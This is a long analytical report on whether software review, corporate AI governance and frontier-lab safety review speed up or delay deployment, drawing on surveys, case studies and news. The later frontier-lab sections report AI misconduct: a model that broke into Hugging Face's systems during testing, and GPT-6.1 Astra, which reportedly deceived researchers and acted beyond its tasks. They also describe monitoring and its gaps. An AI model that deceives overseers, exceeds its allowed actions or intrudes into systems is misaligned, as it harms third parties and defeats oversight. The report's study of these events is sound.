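Even a colleague's review takes time. In 2019, DORA suggested that heavier code review and approval might explain why lead times in its top-performing group had grown from less than an hour to between an hour and a day. AI has since made writing code much faster, so colleagues have more code to review.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 people. *DORA 2025*, a summary by the programme's head, Nathen Harvey (2025), reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. This result concerns teams' use of AI, so it does not show which form of review works best.

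In its report on the returns from AI, DORA (2026) predicts that most organisations will become less productive for a while after adopting AI. One cause it lists is a "verification tax", the effort of checking what AI produces. InfoQ (2026) relays the report's warning that a larger and faster flow of code can overwhelm manual review.

Newer data suggest that AI-generated changes are already straining software review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the software company JetBrains in which teams reported pressure on reviews. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents an analysis by CircleCI, which sells automated testing, of more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. Daily activity on unfinished changes had risen 40% since early in the year, but most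 teams were not delivering correspondingly faster. The success rate of the main version of teams' software had, however, recovered from a five-year low.

More submissions can make a light review slow even if its rules stay the same, as with the growing number of bank models. By the queue formula, if a team can review 50 changes a week and AI raises submissions from 40 to 48 a week, the average time to a decision grows from half a working day to two and a half days.

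A team could shorten the queue by using automated tests to approve changes that are easy to undo and having colleagues review only the rest. This would save time only if the tests caught most of the faults that colleagues used to find. Otherwise, the team would spend the saved time on repairs. DORA's finding on stability suggests that this is a real danger for teams using AI.

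## AI governance and AI adoption in companies

Companies also decide whether their staff and customers may use AI, and the claim that review speeds up deployment is especially common here. In one 2026 survey, companies with mature AI governance were more than three times as likely as those with developing programmes to have AI agents in production, meaning in real use rather than testing. In another, 99% of technology leaders said that governance or risk reviews had delayed AI projects. Both results can be accurate, because the first compares companies with one another and the second concerns projects within companies. Neither shows whether more review would lead a given company to deploy AI sooner or later.

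### From intake form to monitoring

Suppose the complaints team at an insurer wants an AI tool that drafts replies to customers. The team fills in an intake form describing what the tool does, who supplies it and what data it uses. A reviewer uses the answers to assign a risk tier. A tool that summarises staff meetings might go ahead at once, but this one gets a fuller check because it reads customers' letters, which can contain medical details.

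Lawyers read the supplier's contract, security staff test who could access the data, and privacy staff decide whether the law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A committee then approves the tool, perhaps on condition that an employee reads every draft before sending it. After launch, someone checks the drafts for mistakes.

Many companies practise only some parts of AI governance. In a 2025 survey by Gradient Flow, which publishes an AI newsletter, 45% of respondents said their organisation had a process for evaluating the risks of AI projects, and 48% said it monitored AI systems in production.

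AI agents can also need review after launch because they act on their own. State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) describes a four-tier scheme. An agent does low-risk work, such as scheduling, by itself and keeps a log. It does medium-risk work, such as data analysis, without waiting for approval, but a person checks the result within 24 hours and can reverse it. The agent needs approval before doing anything that involves financial systems, and only people can make legal commitments.

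The alternative is to have a person approve every action, as 32% of companies with agents did in the survey the article covers. If an agent proposes 500 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours. If only a tenth need approval, it takes 50 minutes.

### Companies with more governance report more AI

*Enterprise Reality* (2026), a survey by Schellman, reports that 78% of organisations with mature governance had AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those still building their programmes. Schellman, which sells audits and certifies companies' AI management, concludes that governance "doesn't slow down agentic AI innovation". The respondents were 525 Americans who work in or around AI governance at organisations with more than 500 employees and at least $100 million in revenue. They answered in April and May 2026 and rated their own organisations'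 governance.

The comparison leaves out the companies in the middle. Of all respondents, 27% called their programme fully mature, and 46% of all organisations had agents in production. If 78% of the mature group did, the figure for everyone else was about 34%. Mature companies were therefore about 2.3 times as likely as all others to have agents in production, which is still a large difference.

The self-ratings are a bigger problem. Although 74% of respondents thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, only 57% said it had a formal governance policy, so some of the "mature" companies may just be confident. Respondents whose agents are running well also have good reason to think their governance is working, while those whose agents are stuck in testing may blame an immature programme.

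*State of AI Agents* (2026), from Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI, uses customers' records rather than their opinions. The data cover more than 20,000 organisations, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. Customers that actively used AI governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that did not. For tools that test the quality of AI output, the ratio was nearly 6.

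The governance product Databricks tracks in the report is its own AI Gateway, software that controls how AI applications use data and how many requests they can make. A company has little need for this software until it has AI applications to control, so the AI projects may well have come before the governance product.

Dataiku bases its claim that governed companies move about ten times faster mainly on this figure. But Databricks counted projects in production and did not measure how long each one took. A company with 120 projects that each took a year has 12 times as many in production as a company with 10 projects that each took a month, even though each of its projects took 12 times as long. Dataiku also writes that good governance lets projects complete reviews in hours instead of weeks, but it gives no measurements of review time.

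Domino Data Lab, another seller of AI software, came closer to measuring speed in its April 2026 survey of 639 senior AI leaders, described in Computer Weekly's *Domino Data Lab*. Among organisations with fully integrated AI governance, 75% reported that they were delivering AI significantly faster, compared with 23% of those whose governance was falling behind. These are respondents' impressions of their own improvement, and a company that has improved a lot may still be slower than others.

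Domino also found that 67.5% of organisations whose governance was fully keeping pace with AI activity had agents in "governed production", compared with 17.2% of those whose governance was only partly keeping pace. This result is partly true by definition, because an organisation that runs dozens of agents without governance does not count as having any in governed production. Of all organisations, 41% were piloting or scaling agents without governance.

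In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Google Cloud, 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. The Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* presents governance as what sets successful adopters apart.

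The American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It* reports a similar pattern, but groups organisations by how much they used AI. In its survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders, the organisations that used AI most were more likely to report enforceable, documented governance. This correlation is consistent with companies adding governance as their use of AI grows.

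### Companies whose reviews delay AI projects

The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in ten industries in February and March 2026. When asked to name up to three organisational factors that made AI underperform or fail, 46% chose governance or compliance barriers, 31% insufficient training and 23% unready data, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*.

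This result could reflect too little governance as well as too much. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) calls the same answer governance and compliance "failures". A leader could have chosen it because a chatbot waited four months for a committee, or because a chatbot had to be withdrawn after nobody had tested it. Only 11% named risk and compliance as the function that most needed attention, a slight hint that many who chose the answer saw governance as an obstacle.

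Grant Thornton warns that central review bodies become overwhelmed as AI projects multiply, "creating bottlenecks that slow the business without actually reducing risk", but it also says that organisations with stronger governance adopt AI faster. As evidence, it reports that 74% of organisations with fully integrated AI were very confident of passing a governance audit, compared with 7% of those still piloting. Grant Thornton describes these as the same organisations at different stages of one journey. But it surveyed them only once, so it cannot know whether those now piloting AI will come to resemble those that have fully integrated it.

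Zapier, which sells automation software, reports the most detailed complaints. Its 2026 report, *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, covers 200 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Canada and Europe. Half were executives or directors ("leaders"), and half were managers or senior technical staff ("practitioners"). Among the 100 leaders, 93% said that governance constraints at least occasionally stop AI projects from reaching production. Practitioners were three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks projects.

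The "at least occasionally" threshold is low. A company would meet it by stopping one dangerous project out of fifty, which is what review is meant to do. Delays seem to be much more common than cancellations. 44% of leaders said that when governance holds up a project, teams wait for approval, 27% said teams reduce its scope, another 27% said someone approves an exception or a workaround, and only 2% said teams pause or abandon it.

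Two-thirds of the practitioners said governance delays add at least nine hours a month to their workload, and 36% named waiting for reviews, approvals or escalations as the largest source of daily friction. Three-quarters agreed that their company had clearly documented its expectations, but 69% agreed that those expectations were hard to turn into concrete decisions. A company can therefore publish its rules without giving staff the kind of clarity that DORA's survey linked to faster software delivery, which was knowing every step to approval.

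Zapier's survey excluded companies that had no AI or were only experimenting with it, and nearly all the remaining respondents reported delays. Because so few avoided delays, the survey cannot show how much faster a company would adopt AI without review. Most leaders (61%) said they would prefer slower adoption with stronger controls to faster adoption with more risk.

AvePoint, which sells data governance software, reports a longer delay but a less specific cause. *Why 9 in 10 Organizations Delay AI Deployment by Almost 6 Months* (2026) found that 86.9% of organisations had delayed a generative AI rollout and 86% had delayed AI agents, in both cases by almost six months on average. The leading causes were concerns about data security and data management. Companies may have spent some of that time waiting for a committee and some fixing real problems, such as a shared drive that would have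 let an AI assistant show everyone's salary to the whole company. Such problems would delay a rollout even without a formal review, unless the company launched without fixing them.

### How one company can fit both descriptions

In an invented example, a large company considers 60 AI projects in a year. Its reviewers delay 30 and stop 6, so 54 go into use. A small company without review considers 4 projects and launches them all. The large company's leaders would truthfully tell Zapier that governance delays and stops projects, and would truthfully tell Schellman that they have mature governance and AI in production. Databricks would count 13.5 times as many projects in use there as at the small company. None of these figures measures how many of the 60 projects would have succeeded without review.

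Companies that use more AI need more governance, so adoption may come first, as in the earlier example of a company that grows from two AI tools to two hundred. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing AI agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. If those forecasts are right, many companies will either use agents before their governance is mature or have to develop it quickly.

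Haste can also lead companies to neglect governance. In Gradient Flow's survey, pressure to get products to market was the most common barrier to better AI governance, named by 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders. The survey recruited its 351 participants mainly through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising. Its sponsor, Pacific AI, sells AI governance tools. If companies in a hurry skip governance, some of the fastest companies will be poorly governed, which would make governance look worse for speed than it is. The surveys that show a large gap in favour of governance suggest that other influences outweigh this one, but they do not show that governance itself causes the gap.

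Poorly governed companies may also have more AI than they report. Only 14% of the leaders in Zapier's survey were very confident that they had an accurate, up-to-date view of AI use across their organisation, and 41% had little or no confidence. A company without a complete inventory may miss agents that a sales team set up last month, which would widen the gap in Schellman's survey even if the company had as many agents as one that counted them all.

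Survey sponsors on both sides of the question have a commercial interest in their results. Schellman, Databricks and Domino sell governance services or software, and their surveys associate governance with success. Zapier sells automation, and its survey attributes delays to manual review and recommends building automatic controls into the tools people use. This does not mean the figures are false, but the sponsors chose the questions and the headlines, and an audit firm would be unlikely to publicise a finding that audits make no difference.

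### A threefold gap from firm size alone

Large companies tend to use more AI and have more governance of it. *How Organizations Use AI* finds that among American public companies, adoption of OpenAI's enterprise product is concentrated in the larger and more valuable ones. In Gradient Flow's survey, 19% of organisations with over 5,000 employees had several generative AI systems in production, compared with 4% of those with 500 or fewer. Of the large organisations, 62% had a person or office responsible for AI governance, compared with 36% of the small ones.

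Such differences can produce a gap like Schellman's even if governance has no effect at all. In this invented group of 300 companies, 60% of large companies and 10% of small ones have agents in production, whatever their governance is like:

| Company size | Mature governance: companies | Of these, with agents | Less developed governance: companies | Of these, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
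| Small | 20 | 2 (10%) | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |

In this example, mature governance doesn't make large or small companies more likely to have agents in production. Yet 50% of companies with mature governance have them, against 15% of other companies, because most companies with mature governance are large, and large companies are more likely to have agents in production.

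Governance could even be slowing these companies down. Suppose it halved the chance of having agents in production, to 30% for large companies with mature governance and 5% for small ones. Then 25 of the 100 companies with mature governance would have agents, still ahead of the others, 25% to 15%. The result of Schellman's survey therefore doesn't rule out the idea that governance holds agents back. State of AI claims that it does, accepting that the direction of causation is arguable but insisting that "the drag hypothesis isn't".

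The invented differences in governance are larger than those Gradient Flow measured. If we apply its figures to equal numbers of large and small companies and again assume that governance has no effect, about 13.5% of companies with a governance role would have several systems in production, compared with 9.6% of those without one, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. The comparison is rough because having a governance role is a much weaker test than full maturity. Schellman also excluded companies with 500 or fewer employees. Size therefore probably explains only part of its gap, and other advantages such as money, skilled engineers and interested executives could explain much of the rest.

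Company size could matter more in Databricks' figure, because its customers range from startups to some of the world's largest companies and it counted projects instead of asking whether a company had any. If each large company in the table had 100 projects and each small company had 1, companies with mature governance would average about 80 projects and the others about 11, a more than sevenfold gap, again without any effect of governance. Databricks could check this by comparing customers of the same size in the same industry, but it published no such comparison.

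### What studies over several years have measured

Studies that follow the same companies over time could help show whether governance or fast deployment came first. Recent academic studies follow companies but have measured other things.

*More than just plug and play* (2026), a working paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, links firms' management practices to their adoption of AI, using a British government survey that follows the same firms over time. This gives some support to the idea that AI governance and AI adoption occur together because both are common in well-run companies. A firm that sets targets, keeps records and trains its staff will probably find it easier to write an AI policy and to use AI.

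*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (2025) comes closer to the question of governance. It examines 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls held by large American companies between 2011 and 2021. Companies whose executives paid more attention to responsible AI produced more patents, and those patents had a higher impact. The link was stronger in low-technology industries, so it is not due only to technology companies that both talk about AI and patent a lot.

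But executives can discuss responsible AI without reviewing a single project, and a company can patent an invention it never uses. The study period also ended before the generative AI tools that companies now review came out. The study gives reason to doubt that attention to responsibility stifles invention, but it does not show how long a review takes or whether it is worth doing.

Companies already have the data for a better test. Intake forms record when someone proposed a tool, and the tool's logs show when people started using it. A company introducing a faster review could start with a randomly chosen half of its departments, then compare the time to deployment and the number of incidents between the two halves. The test would cost little because the company already plans to change the process everywhere.

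### FinCo's six-month approval

The most detailed account of a company's AI review is *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (2026), by Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet. It describes a global financial services company, under the pseudonym FinCo, that badly needed to change its review. The three researchers interviewed 17 of FinCo's leaders in 2025. They work with a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that receives funding from member companies.

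After generative AI became popular in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools to write to clients and summarise reports. Alarmed executives responded with a full set of controls. Staff from data, IT and ethics teams agreed on principles. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy. Writing it took hundreds of people almost a year, and it was out of date by the time they finished. FinCo also set up committees to approve each proposed use of AI.

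The committees already had a form of tiered review. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. Even so, a low-risk AI agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

Van der Meulen and colleagues attribute the delay to committees receiving more proposals than they could handle on their fixed schedule, so low-risk proposals waited as long as any others. A monthly meeting alone adds only about two weeks on average, but if a committee can decide 10 proposals a month and receives 15, for example, it will have 60 waiting after a year, and a new one will wait six months. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria without coordinating, which probably added to the delay.

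FinCo had also built FinGPT, an internal version of approved language models, to let staff experiment safely. It masked personal details, logged conversations and blocked outgoing internet traffic. Despite these safeguards, employees needed approval from both the legal team and a committee to use it.

The original account of the FinCo case, by van der Meulen and colleagues, does not support the claim in online summaries that decisions became 50% faster after the company introduced tiered review. FinCo already had risk tiers when decisions were slow, and the account contains no approval times from after the redesign its board ordered.

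The 50% figure comes from a different study, Van der Meulen's *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* (2023), which used a 2022 survey of 342 organisational leaders. Companies that replaced detailed policies with a few broad principles took half as long on average to make complex or high-stakes decisions. The survey covered business decisions in general, not AI review, and it compared different companies at one point in time. Companies that trust their teams with broad principles may also have more capable staff or simpler businesses, either of which could speed up decisions.

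The FinCo account does offer a plausible explanation of how tiering can fail. Sorting proposals by risk saves little time if the low-risk ones still need a committee meeting. Another highly regulated organisation in the same research removed that step. Its teams could start low-risk projects on their own with approved tools, and medium-risk projects could proceed on platforms with built-in controls. Only high-risk projects went to a full committee. Staff assigned the tiers from simple intake forms, without a meeting, and later checked whether a project's risk had grown. This looks like a better design, but van der Meulen and colleagues do not report how long approvals took or how often a risky project ended up in the wrong tier.

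### When staff stop asking for approval

At FinCo, frustrated teams went back to using unapproved AI tools, and this became more common than it had been before the company had any formal governance. Suppliers also began pitching directly to business leaders who could not get projects through the official process. The review therefore delayed teams that followed the rules, and FinCo lost track of AI use outside the process.

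Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is common elsewhere too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. About 61% had avoided revealing when they used it, so even an anonymous survey may miss some violations.

The clearest evidence that slow approval contributes to unapproved AI use comes from Merge's *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026). Merge, a software company, surveyed 1,500 full-time American employees outside IT and security and found that 28% skip asking for permission because IT's approval process is so slow. It also found that 57% would use AI more at work if IT gave them access faster, which suggests that slow review reduces adoption even though some employees bypass it. Both figures rely on employees' explanations of their own behaviour,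 and blaming IT is more comfortable than admitting to ignoring a rule. Many employees may also have had little to fear from skipping approval, since 73% said their company had no formal, enforced policy on access to AI.

Faster approval of AI tools would probably bring some unapproved use into the open, but many people will keep using whatever they find quickest. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT's oversight if the company offered no approved option. But employees who have company AI also use their own tools. Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026, and Dynamic Business reports that 88% of the employees with access to company AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time.

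Shadow AI also distorts measurements of deployment speed. If staff start using a chatbot in January and the company approves it in July, the company records the deployment in July. If it then cuts its approval time to a week, the next tool will appear to reach staff almost six months sooner, although some of them would have used it from the first day without approval. For those staff, faster approval mostly adds protection, such as a contract that stops the supplier from training on the company's data.

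Avoiding internal review can harm a company. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It also cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and those with a lot of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. These companies may also have weaker security in general, so shadow AI may not account for all of the extra cost. Still, a team that bypasses a six-month review to save time can cause an incident that leads its company to ban the technology.

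Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that companies track decision times, unapproved use and incidents together. Growing unapproved use and longer waits are signs that review has become too heavy, while more incidents or gaps in the records suggest it is too light. A company that tracked only decision times could easily mistake a shorter queue for success when staff had stopped submitting their projects.

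## Safety review at frontier AI labs

Most companies in those surveys use AI models that someone else built. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run their own reviews before they sell access. The labs check for much larger dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules for these reviews. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a powerful new model only to selected customers at first, and OpenAI cancelled another shortly before its planned launch.

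Labs rarely publish how long a review took or when they originally planned to release a model. The evidence on speed therefore comes mostly from announcements and news reports, and it has no comparison group.

### From capability tests to a threshold

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The basic procedure is similar at each lab. Staff test what a new model can do, for instance whether it can break into a practice network. If the model reaches a threshold set in advance, the lab must add safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. Senior managers then decide whether to deploy the model. This is a form of tiered review in which the tier depends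 on the model's measured abilities.

Safety tests often give no clear answer. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule this out for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened its controls because of that doubt alone, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had a similar problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but described the necessary assessments as "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

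### Who decides and who can change the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

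OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework gave the company more room to release risky models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The new version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible than the old one, but concludes that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

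Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in its current version since 8 July, has thresholds for four kinds of model:

- one that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- one that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones
- one that has enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work
- one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up

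Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the models in use. They also write a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model when it is released. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If their case for deployment depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

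Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current rules, describes the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Safety reviewers at frontier AI labs have plenty of expertise but are less independent than a bank's validators, most of whom report to a separate risk department. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue. At Anthropic, the two people who decide on releases also propose changes to the safety policy, although the board has to approve those changes.

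Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The original committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now commits to delay only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and either Anthropic clearly leads its competitors or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

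Published requirements can speed up a review, as they did at the FDA, but they help a lab's staff only if the same requirements still apply when their model is ready. Some of Anthropic's changes to its requirements only clarified the wording or strengthened outside checks. Rules for such a new technology probably need frequent correction, but frequent changes make it harder for staff to prepare for a review.

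Anthropic has also put the quality of its tests ahead of finishing them on time at least once. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit because staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. This was probably sensible, given the safety problems of drugs approved just before a deadline, though it leaves more time between checks.

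### How labs talk about speed

Frontier AI labs rarely promise that safety review will speed up deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes close when it says that the framework "enables Google’s AI innovation and deployment", but it does not claim that models come out sooner.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its first safety policy could require a pause, but would also encourage staff to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling", meaning the training of more powerful models. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

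When labs discuss particular decisions, they more often mention downsides. Anthropic writes in its current policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in August that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

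OpenAI's admissions of delay are more credible than a sales claim because delay hurts a company that is racing its competitors. However, OpenAI made them weeks after one of its models had broken into another company's systems, when it had good reason to want to appear careful. Zuckerberg had a similar motive when he predicted that privacy review would slow Facebook down.

If a lab's own rules forbid releasing a dangerous model without certain safeguards, building them makes the release possible. But a lab with no such rule could have released the model as soon as it was ready, so this is little evidence that review speeds up deployment compared with having no review. The evidence would be stronger if customers, a government or an accident would otherwise have stopped the release. In June 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access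 customer by customer over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

### Testing that shrank from months to days

The clearest evidence of faster review at a frontier lab comes from staff who thought it was too fast. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

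In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for checks that had previously taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, which may well be true. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they may miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

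Later changes have been harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the company's response that the team still exists.

### Safeguards, delays and restricted releases

Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards but could not rule it out. It did not announce a delay, possibly because it had published plans for the safeguards seven months earlier and could build them while developing the model. Hospitals also saved time by working in parallel, starting their contracts and ethics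 review together.

Anthropic also narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch, so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users misusing the model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a lab can change its own requirements.

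In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. OpenAI wanted more time for safety tests, though Aidan Clark, who led the work, also told the public that the team wanted to be proud of the model "along every axis", according to Samaa TV. The company released it on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Extra caution makes sense for such a model because a lab cannot recall downloaded copies the way a software team can undo a change.

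In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

OpenAI released its own model with critical cyber abilities, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it was slowing the model's development. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in a programme called Daybreak got it first, with broad availability to follow. The 27 days don't measure the delay, because OpenAI had published no earlier release date. They do show that a lab can go from an unexpected danger to a restricted release in about four weeks, but outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether the safeguards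 were good enough.

Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This version gave up on tasks less easily than earlier ones, but the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers may have waited only weeks for an improved model.

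| Model | Release | Review or safeguard | Reported delay or restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months of testing | None reported beyond the testing | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Main safety tests in one week | None; launch date already set | The Washington Post |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | None reported | Financial Times |
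| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | None reported | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | August 2025 | More safety tests | About three weeks | Samaa TV |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Concern about cyber abilities | Selected organisations only; safer version in June | Axios |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | Request from the US government (outside review) | Government asked for access customer by customer | Stan |
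| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Rated Critical for cybersecurity | Development slowed; selected customers first | Constellation Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | Internal tests of its behaviour | Cancelled before an October launch | Gangwar |

The table cannot show the average effect of review, because journalists report cancelled models and rushed tests but rarely models that passed review on schedule. Comparing restricted with unrestricted releases would also introduce selection bias, because the most dangerous models get the strictest safeguards. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, however, review did stop a release that OpenAI had already scheduled.

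### What a missing check cost OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 offers some support for the idea that review can save time. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring software on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

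The disruption lasted months. OpenAI immediately paused any use of its frontier models in research that could run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI did not describe resuming frontier training, with stronger defences, until it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

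As with Swedbank's outage, a check might have caused a much shorter delay than the incident did. But monitoring might not have stopped the break-in. Under the system OpenAI has since adopted, staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity, and a capable model can do a lot in that time. OpenAI also attributes the slowdown partly to its findings about Astra, which would have required stricter controls anyway.

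Monitoring also requires computing for as long as the model runs, whereas a hospital's ethics review mostly ends when the trial starts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company cannot use this extra computing for research or customers, and measures of review time do not include it.

### Models that staff do not want to release

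On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

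Nobody surveyed the staff, so "many" could mean a large minority or a majority. Advertising seems an unlikely explanation for the rumour that a model is too powerful to sell, because some of these employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which reflects badly on their employers.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay came long before any release review, so it would not appear in a study that measured only the time from finished model to launch.

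Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. Time to deployment could then mean either time to internal use or time to release, because a model could help a lab's own researchers for months, or indefinitely, without reaching a customer. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's break-in came from a model it had not released. A review that begins only when a lab wants to sell a model would have missed it. Anthropic's policy now covers some internal models, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Both measures move review earlier, so it can delay research as well as sales.

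### Outside assessors and what they can publish

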